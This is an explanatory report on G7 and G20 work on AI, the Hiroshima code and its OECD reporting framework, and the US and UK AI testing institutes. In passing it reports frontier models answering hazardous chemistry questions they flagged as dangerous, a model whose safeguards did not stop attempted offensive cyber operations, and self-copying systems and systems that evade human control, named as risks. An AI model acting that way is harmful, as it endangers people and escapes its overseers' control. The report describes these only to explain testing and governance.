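# The G7 and G20 on artificial intelligence, and how their work overlaps with that of AI safety institutes

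## What are the G7, the G20 and the AI safety institutes, and what can each of them do?

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal forums of governments. Their leaders and ministers meet through the year and publish agreed texts, which for some years have covered artificial intelligence among other subjects. A meeting typically produces principles, a voluntary code or a declaration, which commits leaders or ministers politically but not legally. AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, and the oldest dates from 2023. They produce test results and guidance on how to run tests. Ten governments and blocs pool their testing work in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

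Many of the same governments sit in all three, which is where the question of overlap comes from.

### The G7

The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. All but Canada first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, France, after the first oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission, the EU's executive, in 1977. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others excluded it over its invasion of Crimea. The group has no treaty and no permanent secretariat, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the G7*. The French foreign ministry says in *France's action in the G7* (2026) that the G7 also has no legal existence and no official members.

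The G7 has a one-year presidency instead of an organisation. The presidency rotates in the order France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. The EU never holds it. The government that holds the presidency sets the year's priorities, hosts the leaders' summit, organises the ministers' meetings, decides which outside countries to invite and supplies the resources for this work. France holds the presidency in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027.

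Leaders usually meet once a year, and ministers and officials do most of the work. France planned seven ministerial tracks for 2026 (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs) and almost 60 working groups of officials. Canada's 2025 list was slightly different, with a meeting for labour ministers and none for trade ministers. Both lists included digital ministers, who handle most of the detailed work on AI before it reaches the leaders.

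The members decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a single government can keep a sentence out of a text by refusing to accept it. The texts are not legally binding. *The Group of Seven*, by the German Federal Ministry of Health, argues that G7 decisions still carry weight because of the members' combined political and economic power, and that many other countries and international organisations look to them. Germany is itself a member of the group, but the claim has some support. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards that governments around the world use against money laundering, began as a G7 initiative.

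### The G20

The G7 finance ministers created the G20 in 1999, after the financial crisis of 1997–99, as a forum for finance ministers and central bank governors that would include the larger emerging economies. John Kirton, who directs the G20 Research Group, described it that year in *The G20* as a body for deliberating and not for deciding. National leaders first met as the G20 in Washington in November 2008, during the next financial crisis, and have met once a year since 2011. The members are now 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, which the others invited to join in 2023. They account for 85 percent of world output and about two-thirds of the world's population, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Does the G20 Do?*.

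Work reaches the G20 leaders along two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors run one, and they still meet on their own, often around the meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, run the other and oversee the working groups on everything outside finance. Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, those topics included the digital economy. The sherpas also negotiate the declaration that the leaders issue at their summit, according to the Global Summitry Project's *About the G20*.

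Like the G7, the G20 has no permanent secretariat or staff. The presidency rotates among groups of member countries, and the past, present and next hosts form a "troika" meant to provide continuity. The G20 also decides by consensus, and its decisions also lack the force of international law, although the Council on Foreign Relations says they have some power to shape global rules and norms. Consensus is harder to reach than in the G7 because its members include China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia as well as the G7 countries.

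When G20 members cannot agree on a joint statement, the chair can issue its own, which commits nobody else. The US Treasury did this in April 2026, after finance ministers met in Washington and discussed the economic effects of the war in Iran. *G20 Miami 2026, Pre-Summit Discussion* (Global Summitry Project, 2026) recounts the episode and also shows how much a determined presidency can change. The United States took the chair on 1 December 2025 and promised to return the group to its "core mission" of growth and prosperity (US Department of State, *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20*, 2025). It appears to have merged the existing working groups into four, one of which covers AI and other emerging technologies under the heading of innovation. It refused to accredit South Africa, a full member, for the April meeting, and invited Poland, which is not a member. France objected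 to South Africa's exclusion but could do little more, because the G20 has no rulebook or secretariat to appeal to.

The United States chairs the G20 in 2026, and the leaders are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United Kingdom is due to chair the G20 in 2027. If the G7 keeps to its rotation, the United States will chair it in 2027 and the United Kingdom in 2028. These two governments founded the first two AI safety institutes.

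### What the OECD does for both

The G7 and G20 have no staff of their own, so for work on AI they rely mostly on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that has permanent analysts and regularly takes part in G20 meetings. For the G7, the OECD runs the questionnaire through which companies publish how they apply the Hiroshima code, the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The AI principles that G20 leaders endorsed in 2019 took their substance from a text that OECD members had adopted a few weeks earlier.

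This arrangement is older than the concern with AI. The French foreign ministry counts the 2021 agreement on international taxation among the G7's achievements, and the Council on Foreign Relations counts the global minimum corporate tax among the G20's. Governments worked out the details at the OECD. The OECD has more authority in the G7, whose members all belong to it, than in the G20, which includes non-members such as China and India. Its work on AI consists of analysis, drafting and collecting what governments and companies report about themselves, and it does not test models.

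### What an AI safety institute is

The AI safety institutes' job is to test AI systems. The British government set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time it hosted the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to stress threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute is part of the government's technology department.

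The American counterpart also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and technical standards agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had been used as an excuse for regulation for too long and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the subject of an executive order covered in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

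The latest change is mostly in wording. The mission that NIST sets out in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the opening of the 2025 announcement almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. It is also to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, assess foreign systems and help industry write voluntary standards. In addition, it is to represent US interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task that would look odd in a purely scientific body. In February 2026, NIST (2026) said that the centre would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network's discussions.

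#### What the tests look like

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, developed in partnership with the US centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Experts chose questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis that someone might ask for good or bad reasons. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The models generally got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent.

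More troublingly, models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, and the researchers found no sign that the models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. The government had picked chemistry as the subject, and Scale had the capacity to build the test. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that it was for the government to decide what to do about the result.

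#### How they get access

An institute can test a model before its release only if the developer cooperates, and in both countries developers do so under voluntary agreements. The terms are not always public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. The centre also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The White House completed that framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to the CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

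Open-weight models are easier for the institutes to access. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download the model and test it. The US centre has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July 2026 it and the British institute jointly evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K3. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026).

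#### Money, staff and independence

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios are evidently based on different accounts, but in either case the US, which has the leading AI companies, has a much smaller testing body than Britain. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the AI readiness tasks that the US government's AI Action Plan assigns to it.

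The centre had other problems in 2026 besides money. In April the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In October, Reuters's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to two White House officials. Critics told the Associated Press that findings might now be softened to suit the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

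An administration can do all this partly because no law specifically establishes the centre. A bill by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would establish it in law, and the House science committee advanced the bill in June, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

#### Testing without regulating

Neither institute can license a model, fine a company or block a release. The Associated Press compared them with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. The two institutes can test models and, when their governments allow it, publish the results, but they cannot prescribe standards. Most other members of the Network are in a similar position.

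The EU's AI Office is the exception because it enforces a binding law. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, require access to a model in order to evaluate it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A company that refuses to work with the British institute damages their relationship but does not risk a fine.

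### Who belongs to what

The UK government listed ten members of the Network in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published in July after a meeting in Seoul, lists the same ten.

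| Member | G7 | G20 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Takes part, never presides | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU |
| Australia, South Korea | No | Yes | Yes |
| Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | No | Yes | No |
| African Union | No | Yes | No |
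| Kenya, Singapore | No | No | Yes |

Five of the seven G7 countries take part in the Network directly, as does the EU. Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU. Eight of the G20's 21 members take part directly, while ten countries and the African Union are not represented at all. Those ten include China, whose companies built both of the foreign models that the US centre tested in mid-2026. Having an institute does not make a country a member of the Network. India announced an institute in January 2025 but is still not a member.

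Conversely, Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network but not to the G7 or the G20. Kenya has an indirect link to the G20 through the African Union, and Singapore is on the American guest list for the G20 summit in Miami.

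## What does the G7's Hiroshima code ask of AI developers, and what have their reports shown?

The Hiroshima code is the main product of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports on how organisations apply the code, including some from the largest American AI companies and two from a preparatory school in South Korea. The reports are a useful record of what developers are prepared to tell the public about their safety work, but weaker evidence of what they do, because the OECD does not check whether the answers are true.

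### From the Hiroshima summit to a code

The process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The leaders told their ministers to develop an international framework for advanced AI. On 30 October 2023 they announced that they had agreed on 11 guiding principles and a code of conduct, according to National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct* (2023). On 1 December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a larger package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, and the leaders then endorsed it too. The package includes both texts and a second set of principles for everyone who develops or uses AI.

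Seven governments and the EU negotiated the code in five months, which is quick. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the code aligns closely with policies the G7 members already had, which probably made it easier to accept.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on organisations to follow it as a stopgap "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The governments also promised to develop tools for monitoring how organisations apply the code, which led to the OECD questionnaire.

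### The 11 actions

The code is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", but the G7 set no threshold of computing power or capability to define them. Each organisation is to judge the risk itself and apply the actions in proportion to it. Most of the code is worded as what organisations "should" do or "are encouraged" to do, and an organisation that ignores it faces no penalty.

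#### Testing

Under Action 1, the most detailed of the 11, developers should test a system at several points in its life, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method the G7 mentions is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The tests should take place in secure environments, and developers should keep records of their data sets, processes and decisions so that they can trace problems.

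The G7 also listed the risks that developers should look for:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights
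- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting as much as a whole city or field of activity.

This is a broad list for 2023, and it includes the main national security risks that AI safety institutes now test for. But the G7 did not say how to run the tests, what result would make a system too dangerous to release, or who counts as an independent tester. A company can therefore say it has carried out Action 1 whether it hires a consultant for a week of red-teaming or gives a government institute months of access.

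#### Incidents and information sharing

Actions 2 and 4 cover what developers should do when something goes wrong. Under Action 2, they should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, deal with them, and keep records of reported incidents. The G7 encourages developers to consider paying outsiders who find flaws, as many software companies already do.

Action 4 asks developers to share information with each other and with governments, civil society and academics. This includes evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. They should share it with public authorities only "as appropriate", and in ways that protect intellectual property. The G7 did not define what counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name a body to receive the reports.

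#### Telling the public

Under Action 3, a developer should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should describe the safety evaluations, the results of red-teaming, the system's limitations and its likely effects on society. Action 5 covers the developer's organisation, which should adopt and publish policies on governance, risk management and privacy, and train its staff to follow them.

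#### Security, content and data

Under Action 6, developers should protect their systems from theft by storing model weights in a secure environment with limited access, managing vulnerabilities and running a programme to detect insider threats. Under Action 7, they should use watermarks or similar methods, where technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content. The mark should identify the model or service that produced the content but need not identify the user. Under Action 11, developers should manage the quality of the data that go into a system, to reduce harmful bias, and should protect personal data and copyrighted material.

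#### Research, priorities and standards

The remaining actions are looser. Under Action 8, developers should do research on reducing risks. Under Action 9, they should give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, global health and education, a provision so loose that it would be hard for any developer to break. Under Action 10, they should help write international technical standards, including standards for testing methods.

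Outside the 11 actions, the code also says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. This comes closer to a prohibition than the actions do, but here too the developer decides whether a system fits the description.

### How the reporting framework works

The G7 took about 16 months to set up the monitoring it had promised. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, G7 ministers met in Trento and gave the job to the OECD. The OECD helped draft a questionnaire, with advice from businesses, academics and civil society, and piloted it from 9 July to 6 September 2024. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutes and specialist AI auditing firms, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD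 pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The G7 then planned to map existing reporting frameworks to avoid duplication, and to create a brand for participating organisations.

The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor the application of the G7 Hiroshima AI* lists 13 companies that had committed to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and seven Japanese companies. According to the OECD, at least eight of the 13 had also helped develop the framework.

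#### Who may report

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains who can report under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). An organisation can report if it develops or deploys advanced AI systems and is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD's definition of an advanced AI system includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That is much broader than the code's phrase "the most advanced AI systems", and it explains how a school could take part.

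#### What the OECD asks

All the 2025 reports used the first version of the questionnaire, which had 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* matches each section to actions in the code.

| Section | Questions | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
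| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The only question with a yes-or-no answer box is whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. The others are open-ended, and there is no page limit. An organisation can write about one model, the whole company or both.

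#### What the OECD checks

Before publishing a report, the OECD checks that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. It can also ask for supporting information that it does not publish. But according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff will not assess or verify the substance of a submission. The submitting organisation must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

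The OECD then publishes the full report on its website, where it warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Organisations that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire can also have their names and logos listed under the "HAIP Brand", but the OECD says a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand page on grounds that include failing to report for more than a year, giving information that the organisation did not believe to be accurate, and acting inconsistently with its report. The last ground could matter a good deal if enforced, but the OECD does not investigate, so it would presumably have to rely on journalists, researchers or former employees to find the inconsistency.

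### The first round of reports

The OECD announced the first round's initial 19 reports in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Of the 13 companies that had committed in February, 12 reported by the end of April 2025, and Amazon reported on 31 October. The total reached 20 in May, 24 in November and 25 at the end of December, so published accounts of the first round give different numbers depending on the date of the count.

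Bogen and colleagues found that nine of the first 24 organisations to report were Japanese and seven were American. Two each came from Canada and Germany, and one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen of the 24 had at least 250 employees. The twenty-fifth organisation to report was Infosys, an Indian technology company. No organisation from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, all G7 members, reported in the first round.

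#### What the OECD found in them

OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses the first 20 reports. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a blog post, picks out ten findings, including several about risk. Organisations generally reported combining measurements with expert judgement, and many reported red-teaming and using AI tools to help with testing. Organisations that develop highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which they must add safeguards. The larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and described more advanced evaluations. A small number of organisations were looking into security concerns related to artificial general intelligence.

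Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while companies that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but watermarking and similar methods were still being piloted, mainly by larger firms. Organisations often worked with universities and governments on transparency, and less often with civil society.

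Several participants also said that filling in the questionnaire had helped them internally, because technical, legal and executive teams had to work out who was responsible for what. This is some of the better evidence that the framework has had an effect, since participants are well placed to know whether it helped them. Some reported to signal support for international norms, while others were preparing for regulation or reassuring clients.

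An OECD (2025) press release announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The OECD's analysis could not support that claim, because it relied on 20 organisations' descriptions of their own work. All of the organisations had volunteered, and the OECD had verified none of the descriptions. The reports therefore show that developers say they are taking such steps, but don't establish that their systems have become more secure.

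### One question, two answers

OpenAI and Anthropic published their first reports within ten minutes of each other on 15 April 2025, both answering the same questionnaire. Its first question is how the organisation defines and classifies AI risks.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company scores its models under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. If a model scores "High", OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it, and if it scores "Critical", before developing it any further. The company also rates risks by likelihood and impact and classifies them as acceptable, needing mitigation, or unacceptable. The report lists eight areas of concern, including privacy, bias, weak human oversight, and help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

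Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a one-sentence answer that refers the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website.

On the question about testing, OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages between them, had worked on its GPT-4o model before launch. It also named the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo, as partners. Anthropic again referred readers to its hub, but it answered a few questions directly. For example, it explained that all staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy on the risks of more capable models, when they join.

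OpenAI's answer on risk was longer than Anthropic's but not necessarily more informative. It did not give any particular model's score or explain what would make a safeguard sufficient, and its facts about GPT-4o came from a document that OpenAI had already published. Anthropic's hub may well contain more than OpenAI's answer, but Anthropic can change the hub at any time, so someone who follows the reference in late 2026 may not see what was there in April 2025. Both answers met the OECD's requirements because both companies filled in the box, but neither would let an outsider judge which company handles risk better.

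The reports' lengths differ as much as their individual answers. Anthropic's report is 10 pages long, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions.

### Criticisms of the first version

Bogen and colleagues produced the most thorough outside assessment. They read the first 24 reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and surveyed 110 people in the field. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey is a rough guide at best. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and one co-author has since joined Amazon Web Services. The study generally supports the framework and recommends improving it, which makes its criticisms more telling.

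#### Nobody can verify the answers

Most answers were general and hard to check, even the relatively detailed ones. Most organisations did not clearly distinguish current practices from planned ones. They described their red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let a reader judge whether it worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something but not how. They recommend that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and what the auditor found.

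This would be a modest change, as the OECD would not have to audit anyone itself. So far it has dealt with the problem mainly through disclaimers, which are honest, and understandable given that it does not test models. But this means that the G7's "monitoring" tool covers only what companies report.

#### The answers are hard to compare

Thirteen of the 24 organisations wrote about the whole company, ten combined this with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers (organisations that use AI systems built by others), while the rest mixed the two or did something else. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Large companies with many published documents did this most, so the organisations best able to give detailed answers sometimes gave the least detailed ones.

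The OECD acknowledges in a blog post that comparability is "sometimes limited" and attributes this to the broad definition of advanced AI, which it otherwise considers a strength. When researchers who interviewed 11 participants proposed ranking or scoring the reports, the companies objected strongly. They argued that a ranking could punish honesty and discourage organisations from taking part.

This argument has some merit, because a company that admits to a weakness in a voluntary scheme should not come out worse than a competitor that hides one. But it also suits companies with weak practices, and Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps. A ranking of unverified answers would mostly reward good writing, so it makes little sense to rank companies before solving the problem of verification.

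#### Companies have little reason to take part

Careful developers gain little from reporting if readers cannot tell them from careless ones. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework submitted a report. Around half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could take good reports into account when they buy AI systems or award funding, which would give companies a commercial reason to write them.

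The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, welcomed the reports in a June 2025 statement, quoted in its *Hiroshima AI Process*. But it argued that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. CAIDP also wanted a legal duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control. Only the G7's members could impose such a duty, through their own laws.

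### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version of the framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries. Companies again helped draft it. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft contributed to the informal OECD-led task force that developed it.

OECD (2026) lists four main changes. The questionnaire is simpler and more structured. It distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each organisation can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Organisations can refer to tools in the OECD's online catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, and add new ones. The questions also cover newer technology, including AI agents.

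The first two changes, both requested by participants, respond to the complaints about comparability. Two model developers should be easier to compare if they have answered the same structured questions. The OECD did not add verification, and its staff still do not assess the substance of what organisations submit. Organisations still get little more than a place on a website for reporting, although the more than 50 that promised to report in May 2026 evidently saw some value in it.

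#### Why the OECD aimed it at smaller firms

The first round attracted mostly large organisations. Bogen and colleagues found that smaller ones often lacked the staff to work out what to write. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model may also know little about how the developer trained or tested it. Having separate questions for each role should help with both problems.

The motive was also economic. According to the OECD, its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said at the launch that reporting by a wide range of organisations would help firms of all sizes adopt AI. This fits the G7's recent emphasis on adoption but differs from the code's original purpose. The G7 wrote Action 1 with weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models in mind, and a small company that runs a customer service chatbot has little to report about those. Bogen and colleagues had suggested a separate,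 less demanding questionnaire for organisations with limited capacity, so that the OECD would not have to lower its expectations for everyone else.

#### Who has reported since

The OECD's list shows 35 new reports between 2 October and 30 November 2026, for a total of 60 from some 44 organisations. Sixteen of the 35 came from organisations that had also reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Nine first-round participants had not reported again by the end of November, though more than a year had passed since their first reports. They include Amazon and SoftBank, which had both pledged in May to use the new version. Neither Meta nor xAI, two American developers of frontier models, is on the list.

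Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Artefact, a consultancy. Japan, which started the process, supplied the largest group in the first round, and France supplied the largest group of newcomers in the year of its G7 presidency. This suggests that encouragement from the home government matters more for participation than the design of the questionnaire. Cohere, a Canadian company, is the best-known developer of large models among the newcomers. No organisation based in Italy or the United Kingdom has submitted a report yet.

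Of the 55 organisations that the OECD named in May as having promised to report, only about 20 had done so by the end of November. Mistral AI, the leading French model developer, had not. The rest may still report, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. It plans to base its next analysis on reports received by 1 September 2026. That analysis could be the first to compare the same companies' reports from two different years, and it would be more useful if it recorded which of their 2025 plans the companies had carried out.

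### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

In May 2024, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to win support for the process from governments outside the G7. The group had 57 countries and one region by January 2026, according to Bogen and colleagues, and 66 countries and regions by mid-March, according to CAIDP. That is more than three times as many members as the G20. Joining is voluntary and signals political support for the principles, but it does not commit a government to test models or make its companies report.

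The Partners' Community is the Friends Group's counterpart for organisations. It began with 16 members in February 2025, at the group's first in-person meeting in Tokyo, and had 38 by March 2026. They include AI developers such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, international bodies such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, and non-profits such as SaferAI and CAIDP. The partners help governments put the process into practice and encourage developers to submit reports. Most of the developers and deployers in the community had submitted their own by the time of the Brookings study.

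The Friends Group met in person for the second time on 15 and 16 March 2026, again in Tokyo, and announced an action plan for 2026 at the closing ceremony.

The OECD's eligibility rules hinder the Friends Group's work. Bogen and colleagues found that in January 2026, organisations from 13 of the group's countries could not use the reporting framework because their countries met none of the three conditions for eligibility. The 13 included Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Three other members, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, belong to the EU, and it was unclear whether the EU's own adherence to the OECD's recommendation made their organisations eligible. Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the framework to every country in the group. That would add little to the OECD's work, since it carries out few checks, and it would bring in the United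 Arab Emirates, where developers have built large models.

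## What have G7 leaders and ministers agreed on AI since 2024?

The G7 has maintained the Hiroshima code since 2024, but most of its agreements since then aim to get companies and governments to use AI. The risks of frontier models returned to the leaders' agenda in June 2026, days after the United States cut its allies off from two of Anthropic's models. At their summit in Evian, France, the leaders discussed these risks with a group of AI executives for more than two hours. They put only one paragraph on the subject in a statement on economic growth and some passages in an appeal to protect children online.

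### Italy in 2024

The G7 leaders met in Apulia in June 2024 under Italy's presidency. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counts 25 commitments on AI in their texts, about a third of them on jobs and workers' rights. The leaders also promised to create a brand for organisations that report under the Hiroshima code, and said they wanted to avoid "governance fragmentation".

Their one commitment about the safety institutes was to deepen coordination between their "respective institutes and offices focused on AI". They aimed to work towards a shared understanding of risk management and to advance international standards. Kirton's list of commitments for the following year includes nothing similar.

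### Canada in 2025

Under Canada's presidency, the G7 moved towards promoting AI adoption. The leaders issued a "Statement on AI for Prosperity" at Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2025. Kirton counted 130 commitments across the summit's seven statements on particular topics, of which 47 were in the AI statement, more than in any other.

The statement's main initiative for the public sector was the GovAI Grand Challenge. Canada was to host "Rapid Solution Labs", which would look for ways around the obstacles governments face in adopting AI. The leaders also set up a G7 AI Network, or GAIN, to support the challenge, draw up a roadmap for expanding successful projects and compile a catalogue of open-source tools for members to share. GAIN helps governments use AI and does not test models, so its job differs from that of the safety institutes' Network, despite the similar name.

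The leaders launched an AI Adoption Roadmap for small and medium-sized businesses. They promised to keep funding adoption programmes, help firms get computing power, arrange exchanges of skilled workers and publish a common blueprint based on successful examples. They mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process mostly as a way to make businesses and consumers trust AI enough to use it.

The leaders' wording changed too. They wrote of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" at Apulia, but usually of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI at Kananaskis, and the digital ministers used the newer phrase again in 2026. The British and American governments had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in the first half of 2025.

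#### How many of the commitments mention risk?

Kirton writes that only eight of the Kananaskis AI commitments, or 17 percent, recognise any risks. Eight items in the list at the end of the paper carry the label "risks". The paper is inconsistent about the total number of commitments, though the difference has no practical effect. It gives 47 in most places, including a heading and a table, but 49 in the sentence about risk, and the list has 48 numbered items. The 49 is probably a slip, because eight is 17 percent of 47 or 48 but 16 percent of 49.

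One of the eight items Kirton labelled this way is about respecting personal data and intellectual property while helping small firms adopt AI, and another is about preparing workers for change. None of the eight mentions dangerous capabilities or the testing of advanced models. On a strict count, the leaders made no specific commitments at Kananaskis about the risks that safety institutes mainly study.

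Kirton contrasts Kananaskis with Canada's previous summit, at Charlevoix in 2018, where by Kirton's count 21 of 24 AI commitments dealt with risks. The G7 did turn towards adoption, but the fall in this share from 88 percent to 17 percent probably exaggerates the change. The Charlevoix commitments included promoting AI in small companies, exchanging information about training, and involving women and under-represented groups in developing AI. Kirton left only three of the 24 out of the risk category, so it must include some of these. Kirton mostly did not classify similar promises at Kananaskis as dealing with risks.

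#### Toronto and Montréal

G7 ministers followed up on much of this before the end of the year. Energy and environment ministers met in Toronto at the end of October and produced the work plan on energy and AI that the leaders had requested. The industry, digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2025) met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December and agreed a declaration on AI for growth, quantum technologies, the digital economy and supply chains, and a separate statement on the blueprint for small businesses.

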